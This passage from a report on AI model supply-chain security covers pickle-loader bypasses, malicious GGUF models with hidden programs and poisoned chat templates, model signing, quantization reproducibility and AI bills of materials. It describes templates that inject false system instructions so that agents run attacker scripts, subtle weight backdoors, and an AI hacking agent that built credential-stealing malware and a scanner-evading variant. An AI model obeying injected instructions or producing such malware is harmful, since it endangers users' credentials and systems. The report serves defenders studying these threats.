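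The weights-only loader completely stopped the first two attacks but almost never stopped the replaced module. The loader checks names against an allowlist, but not whether the code behind an approved name is the original. PickleBall also checks names, so it would probably fail in the same way. Pradhan and colleagues did not test it because they were testing thousands of models, and PickleBall needs the library's source code and the model's class for each policy.

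The victim has to install the attacker's package before the attacker can get past the weights-only loader, so these results don't mean that the loader is easy to defeat. A malicious package can also do its damage without any model, as the LiteLLM malware did. Using a model file mainly helps the attacker hide the harmful commands, because they are in that file and the package contains only the means to run them. Of the 3,000 most liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face, 31 had the usual file listing packages to install, so instructions to install something do occur but are rare enough that a user should check them carefully. The two attacks that the loader stopped work only if the victim turns it off, though some legitimate models require this too.

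Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded a few examples to four hubs. On Hugging Face, one of five scanners marked the public-package and separate-file attacks as suspicious, and none flagged the replaced module. They count all four hubs as evaded, but GitHub and ModelScope have no scanner for model files, and OpenCSG's scanner never examined the upload. They suggest checking Python's trusted modules for alterations before loading a model. Adding this check to the weights-only loader raised its F1-score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, by 19%.

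### November 2026: malicious GGUF models

Model files that don't use pickle can still hide malware. GGUF, a format introduced in 2023, is popular for running language models on personal computers, often in quantized form. It stores the weights, settings and a chat template in one file. On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) traces them to two accounts and describes two weaknesses the attackers used.

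One weakness of the GGUF format is that a file can contain data that model loaders never read. The beginning of the file lists where each array of weights starts and ends. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read those ranges and ignore everything else, so an attacker can add a program after the last array without affecting how the model runs. The added program cannot start unless something else first extracts it from the file.

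The other weakness is the chat template. A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text. The template is a short program that runs before every reply and assembles this text from the separate messages, marking who wrote each one. In chat-template poisoning, an attacker edits the template to add instructions that the model receives but the user never sees. The programs that run GGUF models usually execute templates in a restricted environment that keeps them from accessing the operating system. This did not hinder these attackers, who only needed to change what the model read and then relied on a person or an AI agent to act on its output.

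The account Mir2k used both weaknesses. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), it created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of which were empty and named after models that people expected soon. The other two offered "uncensored" language models with normal templates and a Windows program hidden at the end of each file. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and let the attacker control the computer. On 26 November the account replaced the templates with ones that made the models begin every answer with a command. If a user copied the command into Windows PowerShell and ran it, it would extract and start the hidden program.

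The three models from the account timdedid were identical and targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the models' template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with command-line access might follow that instruction, but it has no effect in an ordinary chat, where the model can't run commands.

Nobody has published a count of infected computers. The 2,428 downloads are not a count of victims, despite the title of Düzgün's article. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün acknowledges, and a victim also had to run the command or give an agent permission to run it. Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before 26 November received the hidden program but not the template that would have led them to start it.

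The safetensors loader rejects any file that the declared arrays don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't hide a program in unread space. But models in this format also need a chat template, which is usually stored in a separate text file in the same repository. An attacker can poison that file just as easily, so changing the format doesn't remove the risk. A person can at least read the template, unlike the weights. ThreatRoundup recommends that companies review a template once and make the software use their own copy instead of the downloaded one.

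Because the templates were changed after the models were uploaded, scanning a model only once may also miss an attack like this. A scan of the template on 22 November would have found nothing wrong, and a three-day waiting period counted from the first upload could have ended before the attack began. Pinning the repository to a specific version by its hash would have kept out the new template, but it would not have removed the hidden program. Düzgün offers an open-source tool for that, which rebuilds the file without the extra data and leaves the weights unchanged.

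Researchers had demonstrated poisoned templates before criminals used them in the November models. Düzgün cites a July 2025 demonstration by the company Pillar Security and later tests by Fogel and colleagues on 18 models and four programs for running them.

### The models that an AI agent built

Two days before that scan, the security company JFrog found a different attack on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's account. On 24 November a new user published what appeared to be a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Its files contained code to steal credentials but no real weights.

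The attack had three ways to run this code. The model's configuration pointed to Python files in the repository, which run if the user allows the publisher's code through the "trust_remote_code" setting. Some legitimate models with unusual designs need this permission. Two pickle files carried the same code, and the chat template was designed to break out of its restricted environment. Once running, the code would collect passwords and keys from the server and upload them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so the traffic might look like normal use of the site.

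Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the machine that had produced it and published that machine's secrets, including an API key and a database password. JFrog used these secrets to conclude with high confidence that the author was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent had leaked its own secrets by testing the malware on itself. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

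Five hours later the same user published a second model, this time with no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the user's repositories that day, and JFrog found no data from real victims.

PyTorch's weights-only loader would have blocked the pickle files, and the usual restricted environment would have contained the template. Neither protects against the Python files. To guard against those, a user has to leave "trust_remote_code" off, or read the code and pin the version they read. A company can also block its model servers from uploading to Hugging Face, which would have stopped this theft even after the code had run.

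The technique was not especially advanced, and the agent's mistake helped JFrog understand it quickly. But within a day, the agent produced a working credential stealer and then a version that drew no warning. If other criminals can do the same easily, scanners will have to handle many more variants, and blocklists already work poorly against new ones.

### What a count of five leaves out

Five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories is about one in 650,000. Earlier studies found far higher rates. According to Pradhan and colleagues, one project found 91 malicious models among roughly 760,000, or one in 8,400, and ModelTracer found 14 among 12,793, or one in 900. The article *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that an earlier JFrog scan flagged about 100 models, 95% of them made with PyTorch. Some of those may have been other researchers' experiments. The studies used different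 samples and definitions, so we cannot tell from these figures whether attacks have become rarer.

The November count is low partly because it does not include malicious scripts stored beside a model. The scan parsed 572,184 chat templates and checked GGUF files for hidden data, and all five models it reports are GGUF. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware found in trending Hugging Face repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter* (2026) described a copy of an OpenAI release whose loading script installed password-stealing software on Windows. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, over 80 times as many as the five GGUF models together. A safe weights format would not have prevented this, but a signature from OpenAI could have exposed the copy if users had looked for one.

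The scan also recorded only what was online on one day. Hugging Face had already removed both the fake OpenAI release and the ARTEX models. If the site usually removes malware within hours or days, a snapshot will find little of it, even if many people download it first. Some attackers also don't use a model at all. In early December, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described pages that steered visitors towards password-stealing software.

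The scan also could not detect a backdoor in the weights, because such a backdoor contains no code. A template can be hard to judge too. If it includes an instruction to recommend a certain company's product, a reader cannot always tell whether the instruction is an attack or what the publisher intended.

The low count is reasonable evidence that few GGUF models on the site carried these two kinds of attack in late November. A company that downloads a well-known model from its original publisher is therefore unlikely to receive either attack. The count is much weaker evidence about copies, "uncensored" versions and repositories with names similar to famous ones, where most of the attacks described here took place.

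### Which defences a company can use now

Safetensors is the most mature of these defences. It has a public specification, the main model developers use it, and its loader checks every file automatically. It also has the simplest security argument, because the format contains no instructions for an attacker to misuse. A company can require it for all downloaded weights and delete any pickle files that come with them.

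For models that exist only as pickle files, the weights-only loader is the best available choice. It is the default in current versions of PyTorch, and the ShadowPickle attack that got past it works only if the victim installs a malicious package. The loader's main weakness is that libraries and users turn it off when it rejects a model they need. PickleBall could make them less likely to do so, but it is still a research tool, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who knows how it works. For now, a company could open a rejected model on an isolated machine without credentials or network access and convert it to safetensors there.

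Scanners are widely used on Hugging Face and catch known malware with little effort. But they have failed the tests that matter most, in which attackers knew how the scanners worked. A warning is therefore worth investigating, but a clean scan is only weak evidence that a file is safe.

Chat templates and publishers' own Python code have no equivalent of safetensors yet, so somebody has to read them, approve a particular version and review every change. This is feasible for a hospital vendor that uses two or three models, but it would be much harder for a company whose developers try a new model every week.

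## OpenSSF Model Signing: what a signature on a model proves

Safe file formats and restricted loaders stop a model file from running an attacker's code, but they don't show who made the weights or whether somebody has changed them since. A valid model signature addresses this by proving that a particular person or organisation approved these exact files. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, or that its publisher trained it the way they say. It also may not cover the files people run, because many users download a compressed version made by somebody else.

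### How signing and verification work

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues explain in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that model hubs did not show whether an uploaded model was the one its developers meant to release. In June 2025, OpenSSF turned the tool's signature format into a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

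Ordinary signing tools handle one file at a time. A model can consist of dozens of files, and a user who checked only some of them could miss a change in the others. OMS therefore signs a list of all the files at once, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. The publisher's software goes through four steps:

1. It computes a hash of every file, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
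2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called the manifest. If a file is extremely large, it can hash the file in several pieces.
3. It puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes, and signs it.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file. The model's own files stay as they were, so the method works with any format.

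The user's software then checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with those in the manifest. If an attacker has changed one word of a chat template that the manifest lists, the template's hash no longer matches and verification fails.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends that users verify the files after downloading them and again just before loading them. Users may verify only the files they need, such as the safetensors version in a repository that also offers pickle files, but they should then make sure that their program cannot load the unverified files by accident.

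### Signing with an identity: Sigstore

OMS works with ordinary keys and certificates, but anyone who steals a publisher's permanent key can sign malicious models with it until somebody notices. Sigstore, the signing service that LiteLLM now uses, replaces the permanent key with a login.

The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as the company that runs their email. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links this identity to a new key. The publisher's software signs the manifest with the key, then discards the key. Sigstore records the signing in a public log from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed. Users can later check the log to confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Publishers who check the log can also discover signatures that somebody else has made in their name.

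Anyone with an account, including an attacker, can obtain a valid Sigstore signature. Whoever ran the account Mir2k, which uploaded malicious GGUF models in November 2026, could have signed all of them. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the user to specify the identity they expect and the provider that vouches for it. A user who doesn't know which identity a laboratory signs with can't make a useful check. The check also doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the right account or release system, as happened at LiteLLM.

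### The cost of hashing a very large model

To verify a model, a computer has to read and hash every byte of it. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, measured up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, depending on the hash function. Their copy was about 8.6 gigabytes, so at the slowest speed they measured, a 100-gigabyte model would take about five minutes. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate several minutes for 100 gigabytes. They also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is only about a minute per 100 gigabytes, so their figures are approximate.

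The standard way to hash a file is slow partly because the processor combines each piece of the file with the result for the previous piece, so it can't work on both at once. Gan and Ghodsi's software, Sentry, uses a Merkle tree instead. It divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of GPU threads hash the blocks at the same time. The GPU then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until it has a single hash, which changes if any block changes.

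Sentry was up to 269 times as fast as the ordinary method with SHA-3, a hash function for which the test processor had no special instructions. With the more common SHA-256, which modern processors accelerate, it was 1.1 to 30 times as fast on the main test machine and up to 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists SHA-256 and BLAKE2 as the functions in OpenSSF's library, so the SHA-3 result is barely relevant to OMS signatures. The library can also hash a large file in pieces, which might let an ordinary processor with many cores narrow Sentry's speed advantage.

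GPT2-XL was the largest model in the tests. DeepSeek-R1 has about 400 times as many weights and would not fit on one GPU, so the software would have to hash it in parts. Spoczynski and Melara describe how to do this, and say it reduces the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds.

Sentry can also check training data while a GPU loads it. Developers usually shuffle their data, which would change an ordinary hash of the whole dataset. Sentry hashes each example and adds the results, so the total is the same in any order. With small batches of an image dataset, checking on the GPU took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare the data, compared with 41% on a CPU.

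Besides speed, security is a reason to use the GPU. If the main processor checks a model and then copies it to the GPU, an attacker inside the machine could alter the model between the two steps. Hashing the copy already in GPU memory removes most of this risk. But Spoczynski and Melara's approach needs future hardware to prove to an outsider that the GPU did the check correctly.

These time savings matter most to companies that start many servers a day or want to check their models continually. A hospital that installs a new model a few times a year can wait five minutes, so the time hashing takes is a poor reason to skip verification.

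### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025, and shows a "Signed" badge beside each one. To verify a model, the user installs OpenSSF's tool, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs one command. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* advises users to check the tool's hash first, since a fake copy of the tool could approve anything. But users who follow the instructions download the certificate from the same service as the model. Someone who controlled that service could perhaps replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful user would obtain the certificate once and keep it.

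In an experiment, Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signed each model with the uploader's identity during the upload, then checked the signature and displayed the result. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS but also calls the work a prototype, so the Kaggle integration is weak evidence of general use. The study does not name Hugging Face as an adopter.

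Automatic signing takes publishers almost no effort, which should help adoption. But a signature made during upload can't reveal earlier changes. NVIDIA's signatures have the same limitation because it signs its models just before publication. Users who rely on the badge also have to trust the hub, which the signature was supposed to make unnecessary.

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At level 1, the publisher signs the files as they are. At level 2, each signature also refers to the signed models and datasets used to make the model, so a user can trace its origins. At level 3, signed statements also describe the training process, test results and compliance in a form that software can evaluate, so a company could automatically reject any model trained on unapproved data. NVIDIA's signatures provide level 1. When CoSAI published its paper in September 2025, OpenSSF planned to add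 signed provenance to its tool in a later release.

NVIDIA and OpenSSF don't say how many users verify signatures. NVIDIA could probably estimate this from downloads of the signature files, which are separate from the models. Until someone publishes a figure, signing is best treated as a practice of a few large publishers that benefits an unknown share of their users.

### What the signer only claims

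CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim is that the model has a certain hash, which any user can check. A provenance claim is that the publisher made the model by a certain process from certain inputs. A property claim is that the model has some quality, such as a certain test score. For provenance and property claims, the signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered it, but the claim may still be false.

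A signature doesn't prove that a model is safe. If a laboratory unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages and signs the result, the backdoored model will still pass verification. CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. But it overstates the protection when it says that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, because that is true only for users who verify the signature.

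CoSAI says users can respond to a false claim by no longer trusting the publisher who made it. This is a reasonable deterrent if people find out. A user can check a claimed score by rerunning the test, but it is much harder to discover that a publisher lied about the training or that an attacker interfered with it.

### Why nobody can check a model by training it again

For ordinary software, an independent party can check whether a released program was built from its published source code. They compile the code again in the same environment and compare the hash of the result with that of the released program. If an attacker inserted malicious code on the original build server, a clean server will produce a different file. After years of work by developers, over 96% of the packages in one release of the Linux distribution Debian now pass such a test.

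Repeating a training run doesn't produce the same file. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU adds numbers in thousands of parallel threads, and the order can depend on which threads finish first. As Cesarano and Monperrus explain, the training framework may also choose different routines for the same operation, and a new driver can change the arithmetic. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so tiny differences grow over millions of steps.

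Two runs of the same training procedure therefore end with different weights, even if nobody tampers with either. If an independent laboratory repeated the training and got a different hash, it could not tell whether an attacker had altered the original or rounding had differed between the runs. Developers can force a fixed order of operations for a small model on one machine, though this usually slows training. For a large model, the laboratory would also need all the training data and a similar cluster, and would have to pay for the whole run again.

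Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that outsiders could check some steps by repeating them and comparing hashes, because preparing the data, quantizing a model and converting it between formats should give the same result every time. Training itself would need other evidence, such as statistical comparisons between runs or statements signed by the hardware. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether outsiders can in fact repeat quantization.

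### The study of 198 quantized models

People who run a language model on their own computer usually run a quantized version, often in the GGUF format and often made by someone other than the model's developer. The developer's signature on the original weights doesn't cover these quantized files. Hugging Face (2026) says that individuals and small groups who adapt and redistribute models now influence a meaningful part of what typical users can run.

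Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that contained no weights. For one file from each of the remaining 198, they looked for everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion exactly:

- the original weights
- the version of the quantization program
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one, which records how much each weight matters when the model runs on sample text
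- the build environment, meaning the compiler, type of processor and arithmetic settings with which the publisher built the program

None of the 198 repositories recorded all of this, partly because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. So Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, which are publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen cards named the release of llama.cpp, the usual quantization program, but none fully described the build environment. The original weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148 of the models, or 111 if the repository itself had to contain the full-precision weights.

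The zero measures what publishers record, not whether anyone can rebuild the files. Someone can guess the missing settings and check whether the hashes match, as Liu and Tsai did for a small sample.

### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai chose four repositories by one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each contained a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of a Qwen model, for eight files in all. They compared the hash of every array of weights but left out the descriptive data at the start of each file, which included the publisher's local file paths. Using only the information on the model cards, they could reproduce the weights in one of the eight files. Two settings missing from the cards explained most of the failures.

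One was the recipe, the precision that the publisher chose for each array. The publisher had kept some arrays at higher precision than the standard 4-bit recipe that a label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests. The model card didn't mention this, but the quantized file lists the precision of each array, so Liu and Tsai could copy the recipe from there.

The other setting was floating-point contraction, which determines how a processor computes a × b + c. The processor can round after both the multiplication and the addition, or only after the addition. With two-digit rounding, 1.4 × 1.4 − 1.9 comes to 0.1 if the processor rounds twice (2.0 − 1.9) and 0.06 if it rounds once.

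Such small differences can change the quantized file. The quantization program stores weights in small blocks, each with a shared scale and a short code for every weight. With a scale of 0.02, for example, code 7 stands for roughly 0.14. The program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can determine which one it keeps, and a different scale can change the codes in that block.

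The table shows how many arrays matched in each file.

| Model and file | Model card alone (x86) | Both settings supplied (x86) | Both settings supplied (arm64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | All | All |
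| Qwen3.5 4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | At most 170 of 339 | 141 of 339 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8-bit | All | All | All |

With both settings, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers, and five on arm64, the type in phones and recent Apple computers. Two of the three arm64 failures were harmless, because one array in each file contained blocks of zeros that the two processor types write differently, although the values are the same. The 4-bit version of the 7B model could not be reproduced on either processor type. The publisher had made it with an older release of llama.cpp that adapts to the exact processor it is built on, and none of the six configurations Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the file.

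IBM's Granite, a model from another developer, gave a similar result. Rebuilding its 4-bit file from the model card alone matched 263 of 363 arrays, and rebuilding it with the recipe matched all 363. But bartowski had quantized this model too. The trial shows that exact rebuilding can work for recent files from a publisher who discloses a lot, but we don't know how often it would work for other files.

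Liu and Tsai recomputed the publisher's calibration file from the same sample text and with the same program release, but none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The entries typically differed by only about one part in 18,000, yet quantizing with the new file changed 141 of 335 arrays. An outsider who wants to reproduce the arrays exactly therefore needs the publisher's own calibration file and a hash to identify it.

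The contraction problem is easy to fix for new files by compiling llama.cpp with contraction turned off. When Liu and Tsai did this with a newer release, all four quantized formats they tested came out identical on both processor types, while only one did under the default settings. They found no measurable loss of quality in the one model they tested for it. A proposal to turn contraction off by default was still awaiting approval in September 2026.

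### Why signing the quantized file isn't enough

The person who quantized a model could sign the result, which would protect users from later changes by a hub or another attacker. However, the signature wouldn't show that the file came from the original weights. A dishonest publisher could download a trusted model, add a backdoor while quantizing it, and sign the backdoored file, which would then pass every user's signature check.

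Somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the results to connect the two files. Liu and Tsai propose that the publisher sign a record of the recipe, the build settings, and the hashes of the original weights and the calibration file. Independent parties would then rebuild the file and post signed results in a public log, so most users would only need to look up the outcome. None of the signing and attestation specifications that Liu and Tsai examined requires publishers to record the calibration file or describe the build environment. SLSA's provenance format has room for both but doesn't require either.

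Honest rebuilds can differ slightly, so a checker could accept any file that is close enough to its own rebuild, rather than require an exact match. Liu and Tsai found that this works against crude tampering, because an altered code usually moves a weight much further than a rounding difference does. But a checker who doesn't know the build environment has to tolerate more variation. In a model with about 1.5 billion weights, up to two million small random changes could then go undetected.

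An attacker who chooses the changes carefully needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai edited the weights for a single word, keeping every edit below the detection threshold, and made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". This worked on two of the three prompts they tried. If untampered rebuilds always gave identical files, a mismatched hash would reveal even one such edit. This is the main argument for making quantization fully repeatable.

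### Spot checks

Rebuilding a large model takes time, so a checker might prefer to rebuild a random sample of its blocks. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of a model's 1,000 blocks. Each random check has a 99% chance of missing the altered blocks, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the checker never picks the same block twice, 258 checks give the same chance.

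Spot checks are less likely to catch an attacker who changes less of the model. If one block in 1,000 is altered, the checker has to examine 950 blocks to have the same 95% chance of finding it. Real models have far more blocks. Liu and Tsai count about 27 million in a model with 7 billion weights, and if an attacker has altered 100 of them, the same chance requires about 810,000 checks. The checker also has to confirm that it is starting from the right original weights. With an ordinary hash, this means downloading all 14 gigabytes, and at that point a full rebuild is probably simpler.

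### What exact rebuilding still misses

Exact rebuilding shows that a publisher converted the original weights honestly, but it can't detect a problem in those weights. One published attack, *Mind the Gap*, exploits this with full-precision weights that behave normally until somebody quantizes them. An honest rebuild reproduces the malicious file exactly, so the check passes. Liu and Tsai tried the attack's public code on a small model and didn't get it to work, so they have no evidence of their own about how practical the attack is.

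The other inputs have the same weakness. A signed record can prove which calibration file the publisher used, but not that the file is harmless. The chat template passes into the quantized file unchanged, so an exact rebuild would also reproduce a poisoned template. Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp on CPUs. Other popular methods quantize models on GPUs, where exact rebuilding may not be possible.

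A company can avoid the risk of a dishonest quantizer by quantizing the model itself. The hospital vendor could verify the developer's signature on the original weights, quantize them on its own machine and sign the result for its customers. This takes more storage and some expertise, but it doesn't depend on what strangers record about their compilers. The vendor would still have to trust the original developer, and it should test both the original and the quantized version, since an attack like *Mind the Gap* appears only after quantization.

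## The G7 bill of materials for AI: listing what a system contains

A signature shows who approved a model's files, but not what went into making them. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned or a software package malicious, a hospital has to find out quickly whether its AI system depends on it. A bill of materials lists the system's components so that the hospital can check. In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the G7 countries published a guide to what the list should contain for an AI system. Suitable file formats exist, and programs can fill in part of the list automatically, but the entries about training data are often missing and hard to verify.

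### What a bill of materials is for

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including the components of those components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cyber security agency wrote with 17 partner organisations, compares it to a list of ingredients. When LiteLLM 1.82.7 turned out to be malicious, a company with an up-to-date SBOM for each application could have searched the SBOMs for that name and version instead of having to examine the applications one by one.

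If a vulnerable component isn't in a company's SBOM, the company should also be able to conclude that the problem doesn't affect it, but only if the SBOM is complete.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which official texts also call an "SBOM for AI", adds models and datasets to the components listed in a software bill of materials (SBOM). Buyers took an early interest in AIBOMs. Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024) describes the Army's request for ways to produce them automatically.

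### The seven clusters of the G7 list

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements* on 12 May 2026. Agencies of Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan wrote it with the European Commission. It expands the group's 2025 outline, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, into 50 pieces of information, called elements, in seven clusters. The entries in the table are invented and describe the clinical-notes system that the vendor sells to the hospital.

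| Cluster | Elements | What it describes | Example entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AIBOM itself | SBOM author: the vendor |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole system and how its parts exchange data | System data flow: patient record → model → draft note |
| Models | 13 | Each model and how its makers trained it | Model hash value: the hash of the weights |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The data used at every stage | Dataset sensitivity: medical records with personal data |
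| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system runs on | Infrastructure software: the serving program and GPU driver, with versions |
| Security properties | 4 | Protections and known weaknesses | Vulnerability referencing: a link to the vendor's list of known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Measurements of security and operation | Operational performance: 99.9% uptime |

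The G7 text says that the listed elements "are not mandatory" and create no new requirements, although laws in some countries may demand some of the same information. It also says that an AIBOM is not sufficient by itself and has to be connected to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. For example, an AIBOM that includes LiteLLM 1.82.7 does not protect anyone until a program or a person compares it with a warning about that version.

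The agencies considered an element for how much an AI system can decide by itself, but left it out because countries may handle this differently. This leaves a gap for AI agents, because two systems with identical components can carry very different risks if one only drafts text and the other can run commands.

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, supports AIBOMs but criticises the G7 list, which by its count has 48 elements. It argues that a list with no mandatory elements can't serve as a minimum, and that the agencies wrote the list without enough input from the people who would use it. It also criticises some elements as too open-ended. "Security controls", for example, could cover anything from encryption to a lock on the server room, so two suppliers with the same protections might fill it in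 differently.

Their own starting point is an ordinary SBOM plus nine fields for each dataset and nine for each model, such as name, version, licence, supplier and a hash or similar fingerprint. They think the original sources of a dataset, its country of origin and its processing history need more work before everyone can record them the same way. This shorter list would be easier to adopt, but an investigator tracing poisoned data would need the information it leaves for later.

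### The general SBOM list and the two file formats

The G7 elements are meant to be used with those of an ordinary SBOM, which CISA and its partners updated on 29 July 2026. The new version has 17 data fields, nine about the SBOM and eight about each component. Ten of them are new since 2021, including the component's hash and the SBOM author's signature. SBOM authors should now say whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld.

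CISA applies these fields to AI software too, but refers readers to the G7 text for anything specific to AI. An SBOM may leave out files that aren't code, so a supplier could apparently satisfy the July list without mentioning the weights or training data. A hospital that wants this information has to ask for the G7 elements as well.

Both documents describe what to record but do not define a file format. CISA names CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, as two widely used formats. A format specifies how to write a component's name, version or hash so that another company's software can read it. Both formats can now describe models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how the AI fields were added to SPDX. Its evidence that these fields are useful comes from ten interviews with practitioners and one industrial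 case study.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) points out that having two formats causes some confusion and compatibility problems. To address this, CISA says organisations should accept either. A more serious problem is that a valid file in either format can still be nearly empty.

### What 97,940 AIBOMs contained

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of an AIBOM a program could fill in from public information. They collected records of 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran OWASP's AIBOM Generator on each one, which reads the model card, settings and other information in the repository and writes a CycloneDX file.

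The generator also gives each AIBOM a completeness score out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories and multiplies the share of fields present in each category by the points available for that category. It then adds up the results and deducts 5% to 25% if too many important fields are missing.

| Category | Points available | Average share obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
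| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 82% |
| Model card information | 30 | 20% |
| Links to other sources | 10 | 68% |

The mean score was 54.31, and all the scores fell between 46.6 and 68.7. Even these middling scores overstate how much the publishers documented. The generator itself writes the required fields, such as the name of the file format and a serial number. Before deductions, these fields and the metadata gave virtually every model the same 28 points, however little its publisher had written.

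The AIBOMs included a licence for 73% of the models, at least one dataset for 39.35%, technical limitations for 16.74% and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful. The rest contained placeholder text.

A high score isn't evidence that a file is trustworthy either. Many of the 269 models with the top score were copies in the GGUF format, often quantized. The score doesn't account for the gaps in conversion records that Liu and Tsai found in such repositories.

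### Why eleven fields were always empty

Eleven fields were empty in every one of the 97,940 AIBOMs, including intended use, ethical considerations, evaluation metrics and information about training. Some publishers had very likely written about these subjects, since model cards exist partly to cover them. The instructions for OWASP's *AIBOM Generator* use BERT, an older Google language model, as their example, and its model card has a section on intended uses. Erfan and colleagues also collected evaluation metrics from Hugging Face's records, yet the generator never filled in that field.

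The energy fields are further evidence of this. The generator recorded energy consumption for 19 models but never included an amount or a unit, so it probably found mentions of energy use without extracting the figures.

The low number of meaningful descriptions may have a similar cause. The generator has optional settings that use AI to extract more information and to summarise the description. Erfan and colleagues don't mention turning on either setting, and without them the tool may insert its placeholder. OWASP was still working on the extraction when it published *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025).

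Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limitations may have influenced which fields appear. They checked 100 AIBOMs by hand, but compared them with the generator's own score reports, not with the model cards. This check would catch errors in copying the scores but not information that the generator had missed. Comparing a few hundred AIBOMs with their model cards by hand would show how much the generator misses.

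The zeros therefore mostly reflect the tool. The figures for datasets and licences are probably closer to what publishers disclose, because Hugging Face has structured fields for both. Other research confirms that documentation is often poor. *ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025) tried a different generator on 312 models and also ran into incomplete metadata. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and found that only 22% fully documented more than four fifths of their models.

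### Finding every model built on a bad dataset

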